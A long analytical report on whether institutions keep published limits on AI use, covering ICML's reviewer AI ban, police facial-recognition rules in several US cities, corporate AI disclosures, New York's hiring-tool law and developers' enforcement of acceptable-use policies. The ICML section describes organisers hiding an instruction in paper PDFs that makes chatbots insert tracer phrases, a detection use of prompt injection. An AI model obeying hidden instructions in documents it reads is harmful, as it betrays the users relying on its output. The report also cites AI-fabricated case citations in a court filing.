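The rules for reviewers are often stricter than the rules for authors, partly because a reviewer who uploads an unpublished paper to a chatbot shares someone else's confidential work. Evanko and Di Natale studied ten cancer journals that banned generative AI from peer review in late 2023. In the quarter of the ban, the number of reviews their detector flagged fell from 46 to 34. They describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but on these counts it's about 26%, which could be chance. The number then began to rise again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of reviews. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how fast AI use would have grown without the ban.

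The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offers much better evidence. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do, and ICML received 24,661 papers in 2026. In 2025, it had forbidden its reviewers to use AI. For 2026, it published two rules and told each reviewer which one to follow. The conservative rule banned AI at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as spelling checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or write the review.

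Authors could insist on the conservative rule for their paper. About 16% of reviewers said they preferred that rule, 34% preferred the permissive one and half accepted either. The organisers say that no reviewer with a strong preference for the permissive rule had to follow the conservative one, so most of those who broke the conservative rule had agreed to it. But reviewers did not always have a free choice. Anyone who demanded the conservative rule for their own paper had to be willing to review under it, and ICML imposed it on 486 reviewers who joined late.

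*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of each paper, telling AI systems to include two phrases in their reviews. A program picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the odds against any given pair were more than ten billion to one. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in its answer, both phrases would usually appear in the review. People checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had spotted the instruction and was reporting it. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the conservative rule. This makes the method far more reliable than a text detector for accusing individuals.

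ICML caught 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers, that broke its rules on AI use. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who had to review other people's papers as a condition of submitting their own. ICML rejected all 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted. The other 108 reviewers had no submissions that depended on their reviewing. ICML also deleted the offending reviews and removed from the reviewer pool the 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The organisers first announced that all 506 were reciprocal reviewers, but corrected this on 26 March.

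The organisers describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of the total, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers wrote about 53,000 reviews under the conservative rule, which makes the breach rate 1.5%. The rule applied to 63% of reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, so the trap caught about 4.5% of them. Several of the conference's organisers co-wrote the study, though its results do not make the conference look good.

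The real rate was certainly higher. The trap missed anyone who rewrote the chatbot's answer or asked for help without uploading the PDF. News of the trap also spread early in the review period, so careful reviewers could avoid it. Kim and colleagues therefore also surveyed reviewers anonymously after the review process ended, and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram.

| Measure | What it counts | Result under the conservative rule |
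|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews that contained both phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admitted using AI | 22.5% of 732 reviewers |
| Pangram | Reviews labelled AI-generated or mixed | 52% of 500 reviews |

The survey figure is probably too low, because it left out the reviewers the trap had caught, some who used AI presumably didn't admit it even anonymously, and fewer than one in ten reviewers answered. The Pangram figure may overstate breaches, because a detector can pick up traces left by a permitted grammar checker. But simple false positives can't explain much of it, since in the cancer journals the detector wrongly flagged only 4 of 12,908 reviews from before ChatGPT. A reasonable guess is that between a quarter and a half of the reviewers who had to avoid AI used it in some way. Most of them probably didn't use it to write the review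 itself. Across both rules, the most common uses reviewers reported were polishing their own text and understanding the paper.

Breaches were common under the permissive rule too. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under this rule admitted using AI in at least one way it forbade, such as asking AI to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers blamed their workload and said they were unsure what the rule allowed. The hidden phrases appeared in 2.9% of their reviews, but ICML took no action over those reviews.

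ICML's randomised trial shows that the ban still had some effect. The organisers took reviewers who were willing to follow either rule, and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, and randomly assigned 1,008 to the conservative rule and 912 to the permissive rule. Pangram labelled 48.2% of reviews in the conservative group as human-written, against 35.4% in the permissive group. The gap is too large to put down to sampling error, and random assignment rules out selection as an explanation. The ban therefore cut the share of reviews with signs of AI by about a fifth, from about 65% to 52%. The survey also suggests that the policy had an effect, since 62% of reviewers who didn't use AI and explained why mentioned it.

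In the same data, a simple comparison of reviewers who had chosen their rule would have overstated the rule's effect. Pangram labelled 59% of their reviews as human-written under the conservative rule and 29% under the permissive one, a gap of 30 points. If the rule itself accounts for about 13 points, more than half of that gap comes from differences between the people who prefer each rule. These figures are rough, because the samples were small and the trial included nobody who had asked for the permissive rule. A ban might have had less effect on people who wanted to use AI, or more, since they had more AI use to give up.

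ICML also backed its ban with measures that most published restrictions lack. Reviewers had agreed to the ban in advance, saw a reminder on every paper they were assigned, and knew that a breach could get their own submission rejected. The trial measures the combined effect of the ban and these measures. It doesn't isolate the effect of publication, because reviewers in both groups could read both published rules.

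## Do police forces and government agencies keep to their published limits on AI?

Police use of facial recognition leaves more evidence than most uses of AI. The software compares a photo of an unidentified person with a database of photos of people whose names are known. When a search leads to an arrest, there may be emails, a police report and a court case. Reporters, auditors and judges have used these records to compare what police do with what their rules allow.

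Some of these rules are laws that city councils passed, rather than promises that the police made. A force has less reason to follow a law it opposed from the start than a policy it wrote itself, but breaking a law should have worse consequences.

| City | Limit on facial recognition | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Violent crimes and missing persons only; no general surveillance | City council, by law |
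| San Francisco | Ban | City, by law |
| Austin | Ban, except in cases of imminent danger | City council, by resolution |
| New York | Searches only against arrest and parole photos, unless senior officials approve | Police department |
| Evansville, Indiana | No personal use | Police department |
| Detroit | Violent crimes and home invasions only; a match alone cannot justify an arrest | Police department and its oversight board; a lawsuit settlement tightened the rules |

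### New Orleans

The New Orleans council banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after the news site The Lens revealed that the city had been using it despite years of denials. Violent crime then rose, the police and the mayor pressed for a change, and the council lifted the ban in July 2022, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). Under the new rules, officers who wanted to search for a face had to send a still image to a state-run centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on any match. The police also had to report their requests to the council every quarter. The council had considered requiring a judge's approval for each search, but dropped the idea when judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial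 recognition* (2022).

The police then recorded little use of the technology. Between October 2022 and July 2023, officers made 15 requests. They cancelled one, and another failed because it concerned identity fraud, which is not a violent crime. The other 13 produced five possible matches and no arrests. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that a federal audit found 19 requests in 2023, one of which helped investigators. Several investigators told the auditors that they were reluctant to make more requests because the results were slow and rarely useful.

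The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that some officers had a faster option. A private group, Project NOLA, had been sending live alerts to their phones since early 2023. The group, run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had more than 200 cameras that compared passers-by with a watch list of wanted people. When the software found a match, an app gave officers the person's name and location. Project NOLA claims that its cameras played a role in at least 34 arrests. Nobody can verify that number, but the Post found dozens of arrests in police records, court files and the group's own posts, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. The police mentioned none of these cases in their reports to the council. According to those reports, facial recognition had led to only one arrest since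 October 2022, so they probably left out nearly all the arrests in which it played a part.

People in New Orleans disagree about whether the alerts broke the law. The district attorney, Jason Williams, compared Lagarde to a resident who looks out of her window and calls the police. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, argues in the commission's *Face value* that the law lets police use facial recognition if they neither requested it nor controlled the system. That may excuse unsolicited alerts, but detectives also asked for help. In 2024, one sent Lagarde pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Lagarde identified a suspect by his face and put him on the watch list, and a few days later the cameras spotted him and alerted the police. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not facial recognition. A police sergeant told the Post that the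 detective had asked only for video. Even if he is right, council members who relied on the official reports could not have known about the alerts.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn off the alerts in April 2025, after a captain raised concerns and about two months after the Post began requesting records. The alerts then went to Project NOLA's staff, who passed the locations on to police by phone, text and email. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) cites emails showing that officers were still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025. When the researcher who obtained the emails complained, the department replied that sending a photo was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the technology, but the emails came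 from the department's own files. He presumes, without proof, that the practice has continued since November.

Kirkpatrick has tried to change the rule. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that she asked the council to allow live alerts. The proposal's sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). An undated police draft, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would let officers use facial recognition to locate people as well as to identify them, but would require officers to log every request they make to an outside body. If officers complied, the official count would include requests like the one in the phone case.

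### San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco's ban dates from 2019. MacMillan (2024), reporting for The Washington Post, found that the city's police had since asked outside agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match. The police listed these breaches in an annual report to the city's Board of Supervisors, so the official count did include them. A police spokesman acknowledged that the searches broke the law. The city took no action against the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined any officers. In the formula from the first section, the annual report made p, the chance of exposure, very high for these searches, but the loss L was small.

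The report may be incomplete. Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, sued the city in July 2024, alleging that the police had left other violations out of their annual reports, according to KALW (2024), a local radio station. The city's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said police can get a facial recognition search without requesting one by sending neighbouring forces a flyer with a suspect's picture. Someone there may run the picture through facial recognition and send back a name. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". However, the head of a regional intelligence centre told MacMillan that his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a match, whatever the receiving force's policy.

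Even so, the ban probably reduced the use of facial recognition. New York's police used it in 22,000 cases between 2017 and 2019, according to an Amnesty International figure cited in Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. San Francisco has about a tenth as many people, so at the same rate its police would have used it in more than 700 cases a year. They have admitted to six in roughly four years, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. To match New York's rate, they would need to have hidden hundreds of searches for each one they admitted. The comparison is crude, since San Francisco's police might never have used the technology as much as New York's, and a count from before the ban would be better evidence.

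Austin's council tried to prevent this kind of workaround with a 2020 resolution that forbids city employees to use facial recognition or any information obtained from it. But MacMillan found at least 13 searches that police in Leander, a nearby suburb, ran for Austin officers between May 2022 and January 2024. Austin officers had asked for at least six of them. One detective wrote that his robbery unit had referred him to the Leander officer who ran most of the searches, so more than one person knew of the arrangement. The department said that it had never authorised the searches. MacMillan learned of them only through records requests and confidential sources, two years after the emails began.

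These two cities don't show how often bans fail. By May 2024, 21 cities and counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use of facial recognition, according to a trade group that MacMillan cites, and nobody appears to have searched police emails in all of them. Some people doubted the bans before this evidence appeared. When Pittsburgh passed one in 2020, a councillor called it "window dressing" because the city's police could still get results through the state. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found the same problem.

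Police use of AI from before a ban can also be mistaken for a breach of it. Milwaukee's police stopped using facial recognition in February 2026, but *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* (Blake, 2026) reports that prosecutors are still pursuing cases in which police had used it. Those cases began with searches made before the ban.

### When police write the rule themselves

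A city law requires New York's police department to publish its facial recognition policy, but the department wrote the policy's limits itself. Its detectives may compare a suspect's face only with arrest and parole photos, unless senior officials approve a wider search in a particular case. In June 2024, a detective was trying to identify a pro-Palestinian protester at Columbia University who was accused of throwing a rock. A city fire marshal ran a photo of the protester through Clearview AI, a program whose database holds billions of pictures from the internet. The program matched it to high school pictures of a student named Zuhdi Ahmed, and the police arrested him.

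A criminal court later dismissed the case. The judge, Valentina Morales, wrote that the steps in the emails between the detective and the marshal "clearly contravene official NYPD policy", and that the fire department had done what the police could not. Her finding is stronger evidence than most allegations against police forces, because she read the emails and compared them with the written policy. But it concerns one investigation, and the emails became public only because the case reached court.

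The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter asking the city's police watchdog to investigate, describes a possible second way around the policy. In a public lewdness case, the unit that normally runs searches found no match. A few hours later, a unit in the intelligence division found one, and the police arrested Trevis Williams, who did not fit the victim's description. The Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants, doesn't know whether the second unit searched other photos or searched the same ones differently, so the case may not be a breach.

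The police department has since tightened the rule. Its 2023 policy allowed a wider search if any one of three senior officials approved, but the 2026 version of its *Facial Recognition* policy requires approval from all three. The change makes official exceptions harder to get, but it affects only detectives who ask for them.

The Evansville police discovered a breach themselves when they checked their search records before renewing their contract with Clearview. One officer had run far more searches than his casework could explain. He had been looking up people for what the police chief called "social purposes", and had entered the case number of a real incident to disguise the searches. According to Smart Cities Dive, the department suspended him for 21 days without pay, and he later resigned. The chief also announced quarterly audits.

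The searches ran from April to December 2023 and the audit took place in March, so the officer went undetected for at least eleven months. He had acted for himself and gained nothing for the department, so it had little reason to protect him. The detectives in Austin and New York, however, were trying to solve crimes, and a force may be less keen to find breaches that help it do its job. An audit of either department's own search records would also have missed these breaches, because someone else ran the searches.

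### Did new rules cut Detroit's searches?

Detroit provides the strongest evidence that changing a policy can change what police do. Its police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. Since 2019, a published policy has restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions, banned live surveillance and required regular reports to the Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the force. Under the policy, a match is only a lead and can never be the sole basis for an arrest.

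Detroit police arrested at least three people after false facial recognition matches. One of them, Robert Williams, sued, and his 2024 settlement led the department to add stricter rules that August. The new rules required police to have independent evidence linking a person to the crime, in addition to a match, before putting that person in a lineup. The figures below come from BridgeDetroit, a local news site, and from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

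| Year | Searches | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | First full year under the 2019 policy |
| 2021 | 136 | |
| 2023 | 100 | Police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant |
| 2024 | 28 | Settlement; stricter rules from August |
| 2025 | 9 | First full year under the stricter rules |

Searches fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025. The department attributes the decline to the new rules. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, agrees, which carries some weight because the ACLU had sued the department on Williams's behalf. But much of the decline came before the new rules began. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 58 searches in the first seven months of 2024, before the rules took effect. They ran only 28 in the whole year, so even if all 28 came in those seven months, police were already searching at less than half the 2023 rate.

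The department may have changed its habits while negotiating the settlement, in which case the rules contributed to the early decline. Publicity about Woodruff's arrest is another plausible cause. The New York Times covered it in August 2023, and she sued the city, so officers had good reason to be wary of the technology a year before the new rules. Biometric Update considers her case a factor in the 2024 decline. Monthly figures would help to separate these explanations, because a sharp drop in August 2024 would suggest the rules were responsible, and a drop in autumn 2023 would suggest Woodruff's case was.

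A fall in crime can't explain much of the change. Violent crime would have had to fall by about 90% in two years, which has not happened in any large American city. Detectives may also have found the searches less useful. In 2020, 60% of searches produced a possible match, but in 2025 only one of the nine produced a lead. These figures may not be comparable, because "possible match" and "lead" could mean different things in the board's reports. Nine searches are also too few to establish a rate.

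The searches may also have moved elsewhere, as they did in New Orleans, where the official count was low in the same year that officers were getting live alerts. Detroit's police can ask the Michigan State Police to run a search, and the department says it includes these searches in its monthly reports to the board. BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count to check this, but narrowed its request after they asked for $1,000 for the records. Searches that a neighbouring force runs as an informal favour, as happened in Austin, might not appear in either count.

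If the decline is real, publishing limits probably did not cause it. The department had already published limits in 2019, and it ran more searches in 2021 than in 2020. The 2024 rules were stricter, formed part of a legal settlement and followed years of bad publicity.

The number of searches also doesn't show whether the police comply, because the new rules mainly restrict what they may do after a match. The settlement required an audit of every case since 2017 in which the police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. That audit should be much better evidence of compliance. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit, but did not immediately provide a summary.

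### Do agencies know what their staff use?

An agency can't tell whether its staff are following a limit if it doesn't know which systems they use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) found that 14 of them used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and that all 14 used systems owned by outsiders such as state police or private companies. Only one knew which outside systems its employees were using, so the other 13 could not have given the public an accurate account of their use.

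GAO recommended that each of the 13 agencies start tracking these systems and assess their risks. Several have done so. The Secret Service now requires staff to record every use of a partner agency's system, including the system's name, its owner and the date. A rule like this in New Orleans or Austin would have forced officers either to disclose the outside searches or to falsify a record. The FBI began tracking in 2022, but did not give GAO its risk assessments until June 2025, four years after the recommendation. As of March 2026, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives were still not tracking the systems, because they were waiting for a Justice Department policy that was on hold.

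Some laws require agencies to publish what technology they use, and police forces have been slow to obey those laws too. New York's police must report publicly on their surveillance technology, but the city's Department of Investigation has repeatedly found that they don't fully comply. In San Francisco, Secure Justice alleges that the police went four years without submitting 42 of the policies the city's surveillance law requires.

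National governments have set up broader disclosure schemes. A 2020 American executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and the UK has a standard form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. Both schemes depend on what agencies know and choose to report. An agency that lists only the systems it has bought will leave out a search that an employee requested by email from another force. It may also leave out systems it doesn't regard as AI. A draft of the New York police policy said the department's facial recognition software did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The department removed this claim after members of the public pointed out that neither term has a standard definition.

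## What is known about companies that publish limits on their own AI use?

No study appears to have measured how often ordinary companies keep the limits they publish on their own AI use. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to build and use AI responsibly. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews and surveys can't reveal a breach that staff don't know about or won't admit. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) identifies a need for ways to measure the gap between companies' claims about AI and their actual use of it.

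Moreno and Aaronson (2025), in *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, compared four chatbots with the principles their makers publish and found significant gaps. Those makers are AI developers, whereas *Doing versus saying* (2024) covers large firms in general. It found that only a few had implemented responsible-AI practices extensively, and that social pressure pushed firms to design such practices more than to implement them. That would fit a company that publishes a rule to satisfy its critics and then does little to follow it. But the study looked at AI governance as a whole and didn't test whether firms kept particular promises.

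### What companies disclose

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the largest count of company disclosures, covering 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model read each company's public documents, such as annual reports and privacy policies, and filled in a questionnaire only where the documents gave an explicit answer. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

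| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| At least one impact assessment of its AI | 28% |
| A policy that a human oversees its AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

An AI strategy is often a plan to use more AI, so the 43.7% figure is weak evidence about limits. The closest item to a published restriction is a human-oversight policy, which only about one company in eight reports having. Some of those companies may not have published what their policy requires.

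The other 72% of companies report no impact assessment but, as with the White House commitments, some of them may have done one without publishing it. In *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, Fowler (2026), a director at the foundation, writes that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the foundation's data show only that these companies don't report any. The count of companies that do assessments can also be too high, because a company may report an assessment that it did badly or never finished.

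Companies that disclose one AI practice tend to disclose others. Of the 836 that report an impact assessment, 28.7% also report a human-oversight policy, compared with about 6% of the rest (inferred from the totals). This may be because careful companies do both, or because some companies write longer reports. Large companies, which usually have more staff to write reports, also disclose more. For example, 16.4% of those worth at least $50 billion report having independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6% of the smallest.

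About 370 companies in the dataset report a human-oversight policy. A study of compliance could start with them and check whether a person reviews what the AI systems produce. That would require access to the companies' internal records, which the foundation did not have.

### What managers and staff report

Surveys reach people who know how their company uses AI, but most ask about internal rules rather than published limits. Many also come from firms that sell software for monitoring AI or managing data. SAS, one such firm, surveyed 100 technology decision-makers in the UK and Ireland. *UK firms struggle to prove GenAI policy compliance* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70% said their organisation had written rules on staff use of generative AI, but only 12% could show that staff followed them. At most, then, about one in six of the organisations with written rules could prove compliance.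 Staff at the others may still be following the rules, since an organisation that keeps no records of AI use can't prove whether they are.

In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 44% said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. The figure doesn't show how often they did so or how serious the breaches were.

Some staff may break rules they have never heard of. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) asked 65 people at a software organisation about its AI policy. Forty-one knew of no policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and only six said they knew the policy and followed it. The study did not establish whether the organisation had a policy, so there may not have been one.

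None of this is direct evidence about published restrictions. In *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025), most of the people asked at software companies said they had learned of their employers' AI rules through conversations, emails or company-wide announcements. An employee who breaks an internal rule like this has not broken a promise to the public. Staff might follow a published rule more closely because outsiders are watching, or less closely because the company wrote it for outsiders and never explained it to staff.

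### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 let researchers look for the same documents at hundreds of employers. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions have had to get a yearly independent audit, publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. The law requires disclosure but doesn't limit use, even of biased software. Employers didn't take on these duties voluntarily, but their response shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compliance.

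For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University spent up to half an hour per employer in autumn 2023 searching for audits and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, with 11 employers publishing both. Some of the 391 had no New York jobs open at the time, but of the 267 that did, only 14 had published an audit.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because it covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. For example, if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the CV and the interview 30% each, the law applies. If the employer swapped the weights of the score and the interview, the law would no longer apply, provided that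 the employer never used the score to overrule other conclusions. Job applicants can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered.

*Null Compliance* lists seven reasons why an outsider might find nothing. Only some of them involve a breach.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such software | No |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its software |
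| It has decided that its software isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the software |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has put the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, since the law requires a conspicuous audit summary |

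The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such software elsewhere but avoided it for New York jobs in order to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. When employers avoid the tools because of the law, they have no audit to publish, and outsiders cannot distinguish this from a breach.

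Some employers almost certainly broke the law, though. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to publish the results. The published results also look suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt American regulators to look for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. One employer published an audit with low ratios for two groups and then took it down.

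An employer with a bad audit result has a strong reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. If it would, the gain from a breach (g in the formula from the first section) is largest for the employers whose audits the public would most want to see.

Some employers avoided the duty by publishing limits on their use of automated hiring tools. The students found several statements telling applicants that the company did not use such tools, or did not rely on them alone. Nobody outside the company can check either claim, and in the second case the duty may still apply if the tool's score counts for more than any other factor.

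By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 116 public audits, more than the students found. However, the two searches covered different employers, and nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One company could account for several of these, so the number of companies that broke the law may be lower than 17. The review covered only companies that had published an audit, so it left out any employer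 that ignored the law completely.

The department had received very few complaints, but that is poor evidence of compliance, because 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department saw no evidence of widespread breaches. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, but declined to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations. It may since have become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. Repeating the search of the 391 employers would show whether more of them now publish audits.

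### Promises by individual companies

Some consumer brands have published clear limits on their own AI use. In April 2024, Dove promised to keep AI-generated and AI-distorted pictures of women out of its advertisements. In October 2025, the clothing brand Aerie promised not to use AI-generated bodies or people in its content, according to the trade site DesignRush. Aerie had already promised in 2014 not to retouch its models, so its AI pledge may be an example of selection, in which companies publish limits they were already inclined to follow. The pledge is also narrow, since Aerie still uses AI for post-production work such as lighting, according to PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage*.

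Aerie's announcement of its pledge became its most popular Instagram post, and its sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 23% higher than a year earlier. The pledge may have had little to do with that growth, but a brand that advertises its promise probably has more to lose if it is caught breaking it. No obvious breach has come out, but nobody seems to have tested either brand's advertising for AI images, so some breaches could have gone unnoticed.

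Major technology companies have promised to label AI-generated images and videos, but an outside test found that their platforms often don't. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, put up 516 posts containing such material on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label material made with their own AI tools, so the difficulty of recognising a rival's output can't fully explain the failures.

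This is better evidence than most because Indicator knew that every post contained AI material and could count the failures directly. But the promise was about what platforms would tell users about AI content, much of which users post themselves. A platform can break that promise unintentionally through poor software, so the result doesn't show how often companies break limits on their own staff's use of AI.

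In 2024, technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to counter deceptive AI content in elections that included "transparency to the public". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that many signatories did not report their progress despite having several opportunities. Because they had promised transparency, failing to report was arguably a breach in itself. In the foundation's count of impact assessments, by contrast, a company that reported nothing might still have done the work.

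The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell requires its lawyers to verify anything that AI generates, according to the legal news site Legal Cheek. The firm broke this rule in an emergency motion it filed in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited a case that did not exist. The opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors. On 18 April, a senior partner, Andrew Dietderich, apologised to the judge in a letter. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes his admission that the firm's AI policies "were not followed".

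Mukunda (2026) writes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that a second review at the firm had also missed the errors. The firm then rechecked all its filings in the case and found no other errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The public learned of the rule from reports of the apology. If the firm had not published the rule before then, this was a breach of an internal rule, like the breaches that employees admit to in surveys.

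The breach came out because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check each other's citations. Few other companies have an opponent who reads their work so closely. Mukunda reports that a database of similar court incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, many of them from small firms and people without a lawyer. The increase may be because more lawyers are using AI carelessly, or because more judges and opponents are looking for mistakes. We can't tell which from the database, because it contains only the errors that somebody caught.

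## Do AI developers enforce the acceptable-use policies they publish?

An acceptable-use policy restricts a developer's customers, not the developer, so the test is whether the developer looks for breaches and acts on the ones it finds. The same test applies to journals that set AI rules for their authors.

A developer makes its policy binding by writing it into its terms of service or, if people can download the model, into the model's licence. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, and the shortest policy contained six.

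OpenAI described its enforcement in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Automated classifiers search for prompts that break the policy, and human reviewers check that the classifiers work. A user who repeatedly breaks the rules may get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. Banned users can usually appeal. In *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, Anthropic asks them to log in to the banned account and fill in a form. OpenAI promises in *Transparency and content moderation* to reverse its decision if an appeal succeeds.

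Developers also train their models to refuse prohibited requests, which stops many breaches before any punishment is needed. But users don't always know that a developer has restricted them, and those who don't know can't appeal. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

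Monitoring works only if the developer can see what its users do. Twelve of the 30 developers had released their main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone could run the model on their own computer. Klyman adds that copyright law may not cover weights, so a developer might be unable to enforce its licence in court. He still expects most companies to follow these licences because their lawyers avoid risk, and he expects most individuals to have no interest in prohibited content. If he is right, compliance may be high even where developers cannot enforce their policies.

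### What a count of bans leaves out

In 2024, developers disclosed little about how they enforced their acceptable-use policies. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 developers. Ten gave some general details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they told users why they had been punished. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, though it seems unlikely that nobody had broken it. Klyman suggests that some companies may publish a policy as public relations.

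Developers seem to have become less open since then. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. But many of the questions and some of the companies covered had changed, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

Anthropic publishes a count of the accounts it bans. *Platform Security* (2025) gives the figures for late 2024, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives later ones, with updates in January and July 2026.

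| Period | Accounts banned by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

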